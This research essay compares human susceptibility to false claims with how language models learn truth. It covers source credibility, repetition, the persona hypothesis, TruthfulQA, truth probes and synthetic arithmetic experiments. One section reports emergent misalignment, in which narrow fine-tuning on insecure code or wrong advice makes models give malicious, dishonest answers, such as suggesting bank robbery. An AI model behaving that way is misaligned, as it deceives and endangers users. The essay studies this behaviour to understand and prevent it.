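Marion Vorms and colleagues (2022) repeated the Hopi experiment but varied how plausible the sentences were. Distracted participants again tended to remember plausible sentences as true, but they tended to remember implausible ones as false. If hearers accepted every sentence before evaluating it, plausibility could not make this difference.

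Sperber and colleagues suggest that people may interpret an utterance and assess whether to trust it at the same time, and that distraction can cut either process short. This fits both sets of results better. A person can judge plausibility as soon as she understands a sentence, by comparing it with what she already knows. A label such as red print is separate information that she has to connect to the sentence and remember, and information about who said something is usually more like a label. The experiments suggest that distraction interferes more with using the label than with judging plausibility.

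### Keeping the claim and losing the source

Carl Hovland and Walter Weiss found in 1951 that the effect of a source's credibility on readers' opinions can fade within weeks. They gave students articles on topics such as whether a nuclear-powered submarine was feasible. Some students read that the author was the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, and others that the article came from *Pravda*, the Soviet newspaper. The students learned the facts in an article equally well whichever source it had. At first, the net share who moved toward the article's position was about 23% with trustworthy sources and 7% with untrustworthy ones. Four weeks later the difference had disappeared, because the trustworthy sources had lost influence and the untrustworthy ones had gained it.

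Psychologists call the gain the sleeper effect. Two years later, Herbert Kelman and Hovland found that the difference came back when they reminded people who the speaker had been. The participants had stopped thinking of the source when they thought about the claim, but they had not completely forgotten it.

Several later studies failed to find the sleeper effect. Tarcan Kumkale and Dolores Albarracín (2004) combined the available experiments and concluded that it does occur, but mainly when both the message and the reason for doubting it are strong at the start. The effect was also larger when people learned the reason after reading the message. People who know beforehand that a writer is unreliable can doubt each argument as they read it, and that doubt may last longer than doubt raised by a single warning at the end.

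People also find statements more believable when they are repeated. Lynn Hasher, David Goldstein and Thomas Toppino (1977) asked students on three occasions, two weeks apart, to rate how likely 60 plausible statements were to be true. Some of the statements appeared every time. The students grew more confident in those, whether they were true or false, while their confidence in the others hardly changed. Knowing the truth only partly protects people from this effect. Lisa Fazio and colleagues (2015) found that people rated a statement such as "a sari is the short pleated skirt worn by Scots" as more likely to be true if they had already read it, even when they knew that the skirt was a kilt.

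Some trust in repetition is reasonable when the claim comes from independent sources, as with the two biographers who gave the same birthday. In Hasher's experiment, however, the same experimenters supplied the statement every time, so hearing it again was not new evidence. To realize that, people have to remember where they heard the statement before, and they are bad at this. Most of them seem to rely on a feeling of familiarity, which they can have without remembering the source.

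People can pick up false facts from fiction, even though they know they shouldn't rely on it for facts. Elizabeth Marsh, Michelle Meade and Henry Roediger (2003) had students read short stories that mentioned facts about the world in passing, some of them wrong. On a later test of general knowledge, students who had read a wrong fact in a story gave it as the answer more often. They also tended to think they had known it before the experiment. Marsh and Fazio (2006) warned readers that the stories contained errors, but the warning didn't reduce their reliance on the stories.

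This is where human learning looks most like a language model's training, which applies one rule to every kind of text. Marsh's readers knew throughout that they were reading a story, but the false fact still became part of what they believed about the world. The likeness is limited because a person who remembers where she read something can still discount it later, as Kelman and Hovland's participants did when they were reminded of the source.

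### Honest speakers or vigilant hearers

Hugo Mercier, who wrote *Epistemic Vigilance* with Sperber, argues in *Not Born Yesterday* (2020) that people are not gullible. He thinks they make more mistakes by rejecting good information than by accepting bad information. The experiments on advice are among his best evidence, because a person who gives a peer's estimate a weight of 0.27 when 0.44 would be best is taking too little advice.

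Research on news also supports him. Jan Pfänder and Sacha Altay (2025) pooled experiments in which more than 190,000 people from 40 countries judged whether news items were true. On average, people rated true news as more accurate than false news by 1.12 standard deviations, a large effect. They were also somewhat better at recognising false news as false than true news as true, so they erred toward disbelief.

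Bond and DePaulo's judges made the opposite mistake and believed too many of the liars. The difference probably depends on what the hearer already knows or believes. A student with his own guess about the Suez Canal, or a reader with political opinions, has something to check the claim against, while a judge listening to a stranger describe a school course has nothing. The news experiments may also exaggerate people's scepticism, because they usually ask outright whether an item is accurate and often show as many false items as true ones, a far higher share than most people see in their ordinary reading. Marsh's readers, who were asked only to read, were not sceptical enough.

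Michaelian accepts that people make some effort to detect deception, but he thinks testimony is reliable mainly because speakers are mostly honest. Surveys suggest that most people lie rarely and a few people lie a great deal, though he admits that this evidence is limited. He also makes an evolutionary argument. Hearers detect lies barely better than chance, so if lying were common, they would have picked up too many false beliefs to benefit from listening, and communication would have collapsed. Since it did not, he concludes that lying must be rare. Constant monitoring would also tire hearers and offend speakers. He therefore expects hearers to trust by default and check deliberately only when something odd catches their attention, which makes them slightly less accurate but lets them gain a great many true beliefs.

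Michaelian lists three things, other than the fear of discovery, that discourage lying. Liars risk their reputation and, if they have had a normal upbringing, they feel bad. Most importantly, lying is harder than telling the truth, because the liar has to invent a consistent story, suppress the true one and watch how the hearer reacts. In support of this last point, researchers have found that lies are easier to detect when the liar has to do an extra mental task.

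Other evidence makes the costs look small. Bond and DePaulo describe everyday lies as casual, with little guilt or anxiety, and mention that some follow a familiar script and take less effort than a scrupulously truthful answer would. All 16 students whom Bond and colleagues tempted to lie did so, and all they gained was an early exit from a boring task. (They may have felt that the experiment gave them permission, since they also heard that one choice would be better for it.)

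Sperber replies to Michaelian that vigilant hearers keep speakers honest, but this depends on what counts as vigilance. Michaelian counts only catching a lie as it happens, and treats finding out later as ordinary sensitivity to evidence. But a liar loses his reputation only because hearers find out later, remember who told them, and trust him less. If that counts as vigilance, then loss of reputation, one of the three deterrents to lying that Michaelian names, supports Sperber's reply. The other two, effort and guilt, do not depend on hearers in the same way, and could keep many speakers honest even if nobody ever checked.

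Michaelian's argument is also mostly about honesty. He suspects that vigilance contributes little with regard to competence too, because people are generally competent, but he doesn't develop the point. The advice experiments are at least partly evidence against him, since people gave more weight to advisers they thought were experts and less to advice that clashed with what they knew.

He concedes that a strong readiness to believe may have suited small groups, in which people met again and lies were eventually discovered. It may suit modern life less well, because people now deal with far more strangers and often meet them only once. The reader of an unsigned web page is in a worse position still, because she may never learn who wrote it and so may not know whom to trust less if it turns out to be false.

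## Whether models learn a truthful and an untruthful kind of writer

Much of the text in a pretraining corpus is unsigned, so a model often cannot keep a record of who has been right. It could still learn that one kind of writer tends to be right on many subjects.

Joshi and colleagues proposed that language models learn to represent a truthful and an untruthful kind of writer. The proposal was partly meant to explain why other researchers had been able to tell from a model's internal activations whether a statement was true. That finding was puzzling because a model that simply repeated whatever its training text said most often would reflect which claims are popular, but not which are true.

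Their hypothesis starts with agents, meaning individual sources of text such as the BBC, the *New York Times* or the conspiracy site InfoWars. Each agent has its own beliefs and style, and none is right about everything. A model that learned about each agent separately might learn that one is accurate about vaccines and another about elections, but it would have no general notion of a truthful source. To form one, it has to connect agents who are truthful about different things. The hypothesis holds that it can do this if, and only if, those agents share features in the training text, such as a formal style or agreement on certain facts. A cluster of agents with shared features is called a persona. When the model reads a prompt, it infers which persona the text fits, represents that persona in its activations, and continues the text as that persona would.

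The idea that language models model the agents behind text is older. Jacob Andreas set it out in *Language Models as Agent Models*, which also contains the experiment with the invented encyclopedia. In that experiment, the model's record of an author's type affected what it wrote. When Andreas set the model's internal state to the average for articles by one type of author, it generated that type's propositions 89% of the time. He also cites an experiment in which Alec Radford and colleagues trained a model on the text of 82 million Amazon reviews, without the star ratings. A single neuron in the model came to predict whether a rating was good or bad with 92% accuracy, and fixing that neuron at a high or low value controlled whether the model wrote praise or complaint.

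The agents Andreas describes differ in what they believe and want. Joshi and colleagues make the much stronger claim that agents also fall into groups by how reliable they are across subjects. They tested this claim mainly on a set of questions about popular misconceptions.

### TruthfulQA

Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) wrote 817 questions for *TruthfulQA*, such as "What happens if you smash a mirror?", that some people answer wrongly because of a false belief. They tested their first questions on the largest version of GPT-3 and dropped those it consistently answered correctly, which left 437. They then wrote 380 similar questions without testing them on the model. An answer counts as truthful if it asserts nothing false, so "No comment" passes.

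A person with internet access truthfully answered 94% of the questions they tried. The best model, GPT-3 with a prompt that encouraged it to be helpful, truthfully answered 58%. Larger models usually did worse than smaller ones. When asked about a broken mirror, the smallest GPT-3 answered that a mirror is a piece of glass that reflects light, and the largest answered that you would have seven years of bad luck. Larger models did better when Lin and colleagues changed a few words in each question to turn it into ordinary trivia, so the form of the questions was probably not the problem. Lin and colleagues call the errors imitative falsehoods, which are false answers that a model gives because they are likely in its training text, so an ideal text predictor would give them too.

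The pattern has since changed. *New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA*, a January 2025 post by the benchmark's creators, reports that the most capable models now often score highest, and that scores seem to rise with size even in models that have only been pretrained. These pretrained models still do much worse than chat models of similar general ability, which suggests that later training makes models more inclined to tell the truth. If the persona hypothesis is right, that training selected a truthful persona the model already had.

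### What Joshi and colleagues found

If the model infers a persona from the prompt, its activations should show whether its answer will be truthful before it starts writing. Joshi and colleagues gave the TruthfulQA questions to Alpaca, a model fine-tuned to follow instructions, and labeled each answer truthful or not with an automatic judge. They then trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, to predict the label from the model's activations on the question alone. The probe did best at layer 17, with an F1 score of about 65%. (F1 combines the share of a classifier's calls that are right with the share of cases it finds.) Its performance rose as it took in more of the question, and it was no better than guessing on the instruction that preceded every question.

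The signal is real but weak, with the probe's accuracy peaking at about 70%. A rule that always predicted "untruthful" would be right about 61% of the time if Alpaca's share of truthful answers on the whole benchmark matched the 39% it had on a test set. The probe did better on some subjects, such as economics, than on others, such as stereotypes. Joshi and colleagues think it probably picks up a question's style or false assumptions, since it reads the activations before the model answers.

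In the second experiment, they fine-tuned Alpaca on 80% of the TruthfulQA questions, with either truthful or untruthful answers, and tested it on the remaining 164. Learning that blood type does not affect personality doesn't help a model judge whether one day's weather reflects the climate, so any improvement on the test questions should come from something more general than the facts. As controls, they fine-tuned on TriviaQA and MS MARCO, two sets of ordinary questions that have no popular wrong answers. They also tested each model on 83 questions made from BigBench, another collection of misconceptions. The table gives the percentage of truthful answers.

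| Fine-tuning | TruthfulQA, automatic judge | TruthfulQA, human raters | BigBench, human raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39 | 32 | 54 |
| Truthful answers | 74 | 58 | 59 |
| Untruthful answers | 10 | 7 | 31 |
| TriviaQA | 24 | 15 | 45 |
| MS MARCO | 38 | 21 | 49 |

The effect on TruthfulQA is large in both directions, and it held when the fine-tuning data left out whole categories of question, such as superstitions and conspiracies. A fifth of the data worked as well as all of it, which fits the idea that the model was selecting something it already had. On BigBench, only the fall to 31% is clear, because the rise from 54% to 59% is well within the margin of error of about 11 points.

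Neither experiment gives direct evidence about pretraining, so Joshi and colleagues trained a small transformer (the usual type of language model) from scratch on invented arithmetic. Every line named an agent and gave an equation. Each operator had two meanings, such as addition and subtraction, so an equation with 3 and 2 could come out as 5 or 1. The researchers labeled one meaning true and the other false, and gave each agent a probability of using the true one for each operator.

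In one version, agents A and B nearly always used the true meanings and C nearly always used the false ones. In the other, A, B and C were each truthful on only two of the four operators, with little overlap. In both versions, the model also saw equations from four more agents, D to G, but only for three of the operators. G was truthful on all three, D on none, and E and F fell in between. The experiment tested how the model would complete these agents' equations with the fourth operator.

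In the version with a truthful cluster, the model completed G's equations with the true meaning and D's with the false one. In the other version, it tended to complete G's with the false one. Joshi and colleagues explain that the agent most like G, which matched G on two operators, used the false meaning of the fourth. The model was still generalising from similar agents, but similarity no longer predicted truthfulness. They also found that the model's last layer encoded both the true and the false answer, whichever agent it was imitating. The model seems to have computed both and output the one that fit the agent, which would explain why a little fine-tuning can change a model's truthfulness without teaching it new facts.

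The arithmetic experiment is the best evidence that clusters in training text can make a model generalise across subjects. However, it demonstrates only source modelling, because "true" in the experiment is just the name for one of an operator's two meanings, and a model cannot tell from the clusters alone which writers are truthful. The agents' names also appeared at the start of every line, whereas in real text a model usually has to work out from the writing what kind of agent it is reading.

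### Other explanations

Alpaca had already been through instruction training before it was probed. That training consists of answers in one helpful voice, so the model may have learned when to be careful from it rather than from the variety of writers on the web. The fine-tuning results suggest that Alpaca had a general disposition that a few examples could strengthen, but they also don't show when it acquired that disposition. Running both experiments on the underlying pretrained model would help settle this.

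TruthfulQA is also a poor place to look for a general notion of truth, because its true answers differ in style from its false ones. Joshi and colleagues mention in a footnote that many of its questions contain false assumptions and that "no" is often the right answer. A September 2026 audit, *Judging by the Cover*, found that a quarter of the true answers open with a negation, compared with 6% of the false ones. A simple classifier given six surface features of an answer, such as its length and how much it hedges, but not the question, picks out the true answer in 68.9% of cases, compared with 50% for guessing.

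Fine-tuning on such data can teach a model to prefer answers that look true, even when they are false. The audit compared classifiers trained on the full benchmark with classifiers trained on 476 pairs chosen to remove the surface differences, using questions where the false answer had the hedges and the "no". A version of Llama trained on the full benchmark got 27% of these right, far below chance, and one trained on the cleaned set got 45%.

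Joshi and colleagues tested whether their models would write truthful answers, rather than choose between two. But a model that learned to open with "No" would also improve on their test questions, including those from held-out categories. TriviaQA and MS MARCO could not reveal this, because questions without popular wrong answers give a model no reason to learn the habit. This habit would also explain why truthful fine-tuning barely helped on BigBench. Being truthful does include rejecting false assumptions, and a careful writer would say "no" when asked whether breaking a mirror brings bad luck. But the same habit would lead the model to answer wrongly when the surprising answer is "yes".

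A persona could also be tied to agreement with the reader. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) measured how training a model for users' immediate satisfaction changed the link between what it had observed and what it claimed. Cramér's V, which is 0 when two things are unrelated and 1 when one determines the other, fell from 0.575 to 0.269. The model's claims followed the facts less closely, though its answers to multiple-choice questions didn't show that it had become more confused about them. If users prefer confident and pleasant answers, training for their satisfaction may select a persona that only partly overlaps with the truthful one.

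### Characters that spread from one subject to others

Newer experiments test the first half of the hypothesis, that a model can take on a character from examples on a single subject. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues discovered that GPT-4o, a chat model from OpenAI, began giving malicious answers to unrelated questions after they fine-tuned it to write insecure code. Researchers call this effect emergent misalignment. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, got the same result with wrong advice on subjects such as health, law and car maintenance. After training on wrong car advice, GPT-4o answered a request for quick ways to make money by suggesting a bank robbery. Training on correct advice had no such effect.

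To find out what had changed inside the model, Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's activations into a large number of features, many of which respond to a recognisable kind of text. They looked for features that became more active after the bad fine-tuning and that made the model behave worse when turned up and better when turned down. The strongest, which they call the "toxic persona", responds to toxic speech by morally questionable characters. Several others respond to sarcasm, satire or mock advice. They argue that the model learned these characters in pretraining and that fine-tuning amplified them, because a bad character makes bad car advice more probable, and that the model then shows the character's other habits too.

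When Wang and colleagues turned up the toxic persona feature in GPT-4o, the model recommended more illegal acts but made no more factual errors. Turning up a feature for sarcasm and satire did increase factual errors. So a model can represent a malicious speaker without representing an inaccurate one. Satirists, however, know the truth and expect readers to know it too. Neither feature corresponds to a sincere but badly informed writer, such as the owner of the conspiracy site if he has misread medical papers. Such writers may account for much of what is false on the web. Wang and colleagues would probably have missed a feature for sincere error even if GPT-4o had one, because they selected features that produce malicious answers.

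Betley and colleagues had already found that presumed intent matters more than content. When they presented the insecure code as material for a security course, most of the broad misalignment disappeared. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) looked for the character behind this misalignment in a model before any bad fine-tuning, and found a small set of directions in its activations shared by four unrelated subjects. Removing these directions during fine-tuning cut the rate of misaligned answers from 27.7% to 0.0%. Adding them to the model without that fine-tuning raised its rate to as much as 45.4%.

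Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, traced such features to their likely origin by searching a million web documents from a pretraining corpus. The best matches were stories about villains and domination. Fine-tuning on those documents did not reliably make a model misaligned, but fine-tuning on question-and-answer pairs with the same content did. Apparently a model learns what villains are like by reading about them, but needs examples of itself answering like a villain to become one. This is encouraging for pretraining on a mixed corpus. It also means that results from fine-tuning on answers are weak evidence of how strongly a model takes up the claims in an ordinary web page.

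Harmless wrong answers can also have this effect. In *Knowingly Wrong*, Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a version of Qwen, Alibaba's open model, on wrong answers about mathematics, trivia, cooking and sport, sorted by how wrong they were. A mild trivia error put the Eiffel Tower in Madrid, and one of the worst said it was floating in the Gulf of Mexico. When the training errors were mathematical, the share of misaligned answers to unrelated questions rose from 4% after the mildest errors to over 60% after the worst. The traits that rose most inside the model were dishonesty, overconfidence and machiavellianism. The model still gave the true answer a higher probability in multiple-choice questions.

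A listener like the child in the model by Shafto and colleagues might think that someone who puts the tower in Madrid is merely ignorant, but ignorance hardly explains putting it in the Gulf of Mexico. On this reading, training a model on answers that it rates as very improbable pushes it toward a character who says what he does not believe. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues propose something similar, that the damage comes from the conflict between what the model states and what it still represents as true.

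Absurdity could explain the first result just as well, so their second experiment, on false versions of 12 news events, is more persuasive. They generated two sets of training answers for each event. For one set, they instructed the model writing the answers to assert the false outcome and never admit that it was false, then left these instructions out of the training data. For the other, they gave it a coherent story in which the false outcome had happened. In 11 of the 12 cases, the story-based answers led to less misalignment, and models trained on them generally represented the false outcome as true. Training on these answers therefore gave some protection against learning a malicious character, but didn't stop models from learning the falsehood.

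Wang and colleagues found that subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong advice, while *Knowingly Wrong* found the opposite. Scoring may explain part of the difference, because models trained on obviously wrong advice often gave absurd answers, which Wang and colleagues counted as incoherent rather than misaligned. Results also differ on how much bad data it takes. Wang and colleagues saw broad misalignment when a quarter of the health advice was wrong, though the toxic feature was already more active at 5%. *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally* (2025) reports that 1% of misaligned examples in ordinary fine-tuning cut one small model's honesty score by 25% and another's by 8%. Wang and colleagues largely reversed the misalignment with only 120 examples of secure code, much as Joshi and colleagues needed only a fifth of their truthful answers.

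### Truth directions

Researchers proposed the persona hypothesis to explain why they could read the truth of a statement from a model's activations. They usually do this by training a linear probe on statements labeled true or false. The probe finds a direction in the space of activations, called a truth direction, and scores a new statement by how far the statement's activations lie along that direction. (A later section describes a toy model of how such directions form.) If a truthful persona is common to all of a model's training text, one direction might work for every subject.

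Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, found that probes trained to separate true from false statements often fail on other kinds of statement. They trained probes on sentences like "The city of Paris is in France" in a version of Llama with 32 layers, and from layer 4 the probes separated true from false almost perfectly. On sentences like "The city of Paris is not in Australia", the probes from layers 4 to 10 labeled nearly all the true ones false and the false ones true. These probes had learned something closer to whether the city and the country belong together. Probes from the middle layers handled both kinds of sentence. For arithmetic, and for statements that require counting cities in a list, a usable direction appeared only in later layers, and probes trained on simple facts transferred poorly to problems with several steps.

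*The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) trained probes on different tasks and found that most failed on tasks other than their own. It describes most pairs of probe directions as nearly orthogonal (at right angles), although its cut-off of 0.5 for cosine similarity allows angles as small as 60 degrees. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) found that, in its tests, probes generalised well and more capable models represented truth more consistently when a statement was negated. The results differ partly because of how much the test data differed from the data the probes were trained on. According to Poulis and colleagues, earlier probes transferred well between a statement and its logical variants, but less well to broad tests of knowledge.

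Even a perfect truth direction would be weak evidence that models represent truthful and untruthful personas. A model trained on thousands of pages that place Paris in France can recognise a false statement about Paris without representing who would make it. The statements in these tests have no specified writer, so a probe can succeed on them whether or not the model sorts writers by reliability. Joshi and colleagues' probe on the question alone comes closer to testing whether the model sorts writers this way, and it is much less accurate.

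Context does affect the probes, however. Poulis and colleagues cite work by Schouten and colleagues in which placing a premise before a statement shifted the probe's output for that statement. In their own experiments, instructing the model to assess whether a statement was correct changed the truth directions, and it could make probes transfer better between simple factual tasks. A persona account would predict some effect like this, because an instruction to check facts makes the text look like the work of somebody who checks them. A simpler explanation would also predict it, namely that a model does more to compute whether a statement is true when the prompt asks it to.

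## Why true statements can win out when errors disagree with each other

Training might steer a model away from some falsehoods even if the model doesn't represent any kind of writer. True statements describe the same world, so they tend to fit together, while mistakes often have nothing in common. For example, a single rule gives the right answer to every sum, but a model has to memorise random mistakes one by one, so training should favour the rule.

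### Learning a rule from bad answers

Small networks can learn a rule from data full of scattered errors. In *To grok or not to grok*, Doshi, Das and colleagues (2023) trained networks on modular arithmetic, where numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock, after replacing some of the answers with wrong ones. A network could memorise the wrong answers and still solve every new problem. When the researchers added standard techniques that discourage memorising, the networks ignored the wrong answers instead.

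Liu and Lu (2026), in *Unveiling Memorization–Generalization Coexistence*, corrupted up to 80% of the training answers in addition modulo 113. At 80%, the network answered new problems poorly. But networks store modular addition as wave-like patterns in their weights, and when Liu and Lu kept only the strongest wave in each neuron, the network solved new problems almost perfectly. It had learned the rule, but the errors it had memorised were interfering with its answers. It could still learn the rule because the errors were spread across all the possible wrong answers. For example, only about 0.7% of the training problems had an answer exactly three too high, while 20% had the right answer.

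Anyone using that network would have seen only its poor answers, so a network that learns the rule may still output errors. Liu and Lu also found that networks fit the wrong answers slightly faster than the right ones at the very start of training.

### Checking a text against memorised facts

Once a model has memorised some facts, it can use them to predict whether the rest of a text will be accurate. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, by Shauli Ravfogel and colleagues, uses a toy world where a text's two statements are either both true or both random. This setup is based on the assumption that falsehoods also cluster in real text. Unlike the persona hypothesis, this mechanism doesn't require accurate and inaccurate writers to differ in style.

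Suppose half of the texts are accurate, every question has 1,000 possible answers, and the model has already memorised the correct one for each. It reads "The capital of France is Paris. The capital of Peru is" and must predict the next word.

If the model ignores the first sentence, its best prediction gives "Lima" a probability of about 0.50 and each of the 999 other cities about 0.0005. Its loss is then about 0.69 when the text is accurate and about 7.6 when the text is random and names another city. But a random text would name Paris in the first sentence only once in a thousand times, so a text that does is almost certainly accurate. A model that uses this clue can give "Lima" a probability near 1, which cuts its loss almost to zero. If the first sentence had named Oslo, the text would have to be random, and the best prediction would give all 1,000 cities equal probability, for a loss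 of 6.9. In both cases, working out which kind of text it is reading lowers the model's loss by about 0.69.

When there are many possible answers and a fraction ρ of the texts are accurate, the average saving is

H(ρ) = −ρ ln ρ − (1 − ρ) ln(1 − ρ).

The saving is largest when accurate and random texts are equally common. If 99% of the texts are accurate, it shrinks to about 0.06, because the clue matters for few texts.

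Ravfogel and colleagues trained a single-layer transformer on texts of this kind, with 512 subjects, 512 possible answers and 99% of the texts accurate. The model had memorised the facts within about 1,000 batches, but at that stage it gave the right answer a probability near 1 even after a false first statement. A linear probe could not separate true first statements from false ones using the model's activations until about 7,500 batches, or roughly a million examples. At about the same time, the model stopped giving the right answer a high probability after a false statement. When every training text was accurate, the probe never separated true statements from false ones.

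The researchers traced how the simplest version of the model does this. Its single layer adds signals from the subject and the stated answer. If the pair matches what the model has memorised, the signals partly cancel, leaving a smaller activation. Normalisation then rescales all activations to the same size, which magnifies the model's prediction of the next answer after a match, so the model is more confident after a true statement than after a false one.

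They also looked for the effect in ordinary pretrained models. After two false sentences, Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters gave the correct ending of a third sentence a probability about 4.6 times lower than after two true ones. Adding the difference between the model's average activations for true and false statements raised the probability that the false sentences had lowered. They also tracked the change during the training of Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters.

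| Training step | Facts completed correctly | Extra uncertainty after false statements |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.6% | 0.005 |
| 10,000 | 54.7% | 0.286 |
| 80,000 | 82.2% | 0.419 |
| 143,000 | 87.5% | 0.518 |

The last column gives the difference in entropy, a measure of how widely a model spreads its probabilities. This difference kept growing after the model had memorised most of the facts, much as in the toy world. But the two stages overlapped, and the researchers found no evidence that normalisation was responsible in Pythia. Their evidence that falsehoods cluster in real text is also weak. In a collection of news articles, two events from the same article were both labelled "certainly false" about twice as often as expected by chance. The label means that an event did not happen, so an accurate report that two planned strikes were called off would count as containing two falsehoods.

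In the toy world, "true" means only that an answer recurs for the same subject, and false answers are random. A myth that recurred as often as the truth would therefore pass the model's check just as easily.

### Counting all the wrong answers

*Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, by Konstantin Krestnikov, tests what happens when right and wrong answers are equally common. He generated 5,000 math problems, each of which appears once with a correct worked solution and once with a wrong one. For example, 3(2x + 5) − 4x simplifies to 2x + 15. In one corpus, the errors are scattered, meaning they are random, such as a last step that gives 2x + 11. In another, the errors are coherent, meaning every wrong solution to a given type of problem follows the same false rule, such as a(b + c) = ab + c, which gives 2x + 5. He trained transformers from scratch on each corpus.

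Researchers usually test such models by comparing the probability of the right answer with that of one wrong answer. This pairwise test is misleading when a problem has several possible wrong answers. Suppose the right answer appears half the time in a model's training data, and ten wrong answers split the other half equally. If the model copies those frequencies, it gives the right answer a probability of 0.50 and each wrong answer 0.05. The right answer is ten times as likely as any wrong one, so the model gets a perfect score. With only one wrong answer, each would have a probability of 0.50. A researcher could easily conclude that training filters out scattered errors but not coherent ones, although the model only copied the frequencies in both cases.

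The split among wrong answers helps anyone who asks the model a question. *Transcendence* (2024) studied models that predict the moves in human chess games. It proved that sampling at low temperature, which picks the likeliest move more often than its predicted probability, works like a majority vote among the players. Its chess models could beat the best players in their training data this way, but not when the data was less diverse. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (2025) trained models on 100 invented experts, each of whom covered only a fifth of the facts. A model was right over 80% of the time when it always gave its likeliest answer, but did little better than a single expert when it sampled answers in proportion to their probabilities.

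Krestnikov wanted to know whether training gives the right answer more probability than its frequency warrants, so he compared it with every wrong answer that his error generator could produce:

share = P(correct) / [P(correct) + P(wrong₁) + P(wrong₂) + …].

A model that only copies frequencies scores exactly 50%, however many wrong answers there are. In the example above, the right answer has 0.50 and the ten wrong ones share the other 0.50. The table gives his results as percentages.

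| Parameters | Random errors, pairwise test | Random errors, share | One false rule, share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 71.7 | 18.6 | 43.5 |
| 12 million | 84.1 | 31.6 | 45.8 |
| 26 million | 89.2 | 44.1 | 46.4 |
| 86 million | 87.4 | 59.0 | 48.8 |

At 86 million parameters, the pairwise test puts the model 37 points above chance, while the share puts it only 9 points above, so the filter exists but is weak. At smaller sizes, the pairwise test shows a strong effect and the share shows none. The very low shares do not mean that small models favour errors. In a related test with no false solutions in the corpus, the smallest model still gave about a third of the probability to wrong answers because it had not learned the arithmetic well enough, while the largest gave them 0.3%.

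The right answer has no advantage over a single false rule at any size. The shares are slightly below 50% mainly because the false solutions are shorter, and shorter text tends to have a higher probability. When Krestnikov kept only the problems whose solutions were the same length, the shares were between 46.7% and 49.3%.

Correct solutions also had an advantage over random errors in a second corpus, where each problem came with either a right or a wrong solution. The largest model's share there was 59.4%, and the effect was already present at 12 million parameters. The advantage remained when more errors were added to the first corpus. With four random errors for every correct solution, a model that copied frequencies would give the right answer a 20% share, and the largest model gave it 36%.

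### What the author withdrew

An earlier version of Krestnikov's paper made the stronger claim, based on minimum description length, that the harder a false system is to describe, the more training should favour the truth. To test this, Krestnikov gave each type of problem several false rules and picked one at random for each problem. The smallest model's score on the pairwise test rose from 47% with one rule to 79% with two and 90% with ten. But the correct answer's share of the probability did not rise. It was 47.9% with one rule, 47.8% with two and 38.7% with ten. The pairwise score rose because the rest of the probability was split among more wrong answers.

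A second experiment used one false rule at a time, which added a number from a fixed table to a product. Longer tables made the rule harder to describe. As the table grew from one entry to 64, the largest model's score against the one wrong answer in the corpus rose from 55.6% to 71.8%, but its score against all the answers the rule could have produced fell from 55.6% to 51.3%. Krestnikov now presents both experiments as examples of how the pairwise test misleads. He also withdrew the claims that coherent errors do better than the truth and that the truth's advantage over random errors exists at every model size.

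The table with one entry is an exception to the rest of Krestnikov's results. It amounts to always adding the same number, which is as coherent as a false rule can be. The right answer still had an advantage at every size. This rule changed only the first multiplication in a solution and left the later steps correct. Perhaps a false rule does worse when the text around it follows the true one, though he did not test that. In another experiment he added steps that checked a result using a different kind of mathematics, and scores against a coherent false rule rose to between 60% and 71%. He measured this only with the pairwise test.

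### Falsehood that a model can predict

In the experiment that replaced the withdrawn ones, Krestnikov kept the same list of about 17 possible wrong answers per problem and varied the rule for choosing among them in the corpus. In one version the choice was random. In others it depended on digits in the problem, so a model could in principle learn which wrong answer to expect. He tested models with between 418 million and 3.08 billion parameters on new problems. The results below are for models with 474 million parameters.

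| How the corpus chose the wrong answer | Share for the right answer |
|---|---|
| At random | 54.9% |
| By a rule that the model never learned | 54.8% |
| By the sum of three digits | 48.8% |
| By the sum of two digits | 49.2% |
| By one digit | 43.4% |

The right answer had an advantage only when the model could not predict the error. The rule the model did not learn shows this best, because its errors were as systematic as the others but had the same effect as random ones. Astrology is an example of the one-digit case. Its claims vary, since it assigns people twelve different characters, but anyone with a birth date and the table can predict which character a person will get.

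The 43.4% does not prove that the model had come to favour the false system. When Krestnikov compared the right answer with only the wrong answer the rule selected, the right answer still received 65% of the probability. The rest of the probability on false answers went to other wrong answers, which could mean the model had become less sure of its arithmetic. The two corpora also contained different problems, so they may not have been exactly equal in difficulty.

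If this pattern holds for ordinary text, training gives little protection against the falsehoods that spread best. People who think a broken mirror brings bad luck nearly all say it lasts seven years. Propagandists agree on a story and repeat it. Copying can also make an isolated error consistent across sources. If fifty sites copy a wrong birthday from one website, it may appear often enough for a model to learn it instead of the right date.

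When false solutions all follow a single rule, the model favours whichever answer is more frequent. Krestnikov's smallest model favoured the false answer in 72% of comparisons when such solutions made up 60% of the corpus, and in 90% when they made up 80%. The pairwise test is fair here because there is only one wrong answer to compare.

### From arithmetic to web text

Krestnikov also tried his comparison on 20,000 paragraphs from Wikipedia. In one corpus, he mixed the originals with copies in which he replaced each name with a random one of the same type, so France might become Brazil in one place and Norway in another. In the other, he kept the replacements consistent, so France always became Japan and Paris always became Tokyo. He then tested the models on 2,000 pairs of new paragraphs.

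With consistent replacements, the models gave the true paragraph the higher probability in only 46–49% of pairs, so they showed no preference for the true version. With random replacements, they did so in 70–71%, but this is not evidence of filtering. A typical paragraph had eight names and so many possible false versions that each one was rare. A model that only copied frequencies would therefore have favored the true paragraph in almost every pair. Paragraphs with a single name were also hard to use as a test. They had about 2,800 possible false versions, and even a model trained on unaltered Wikipedia gave the true one only 5.6% of the probability.

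The result for coherent falsehood also holds for natural sentences, at least in small models. The advantage of truth over scattered errors has been shown only in mathematics, and even there it may depend on the model's design. At about 415 million parameters, the right answer's share was 56.8% in one type of transformer and 51.2%, barely above chance, in another. The largest models had 3.08 billion parameters and were trained only on synthetic mathematics.

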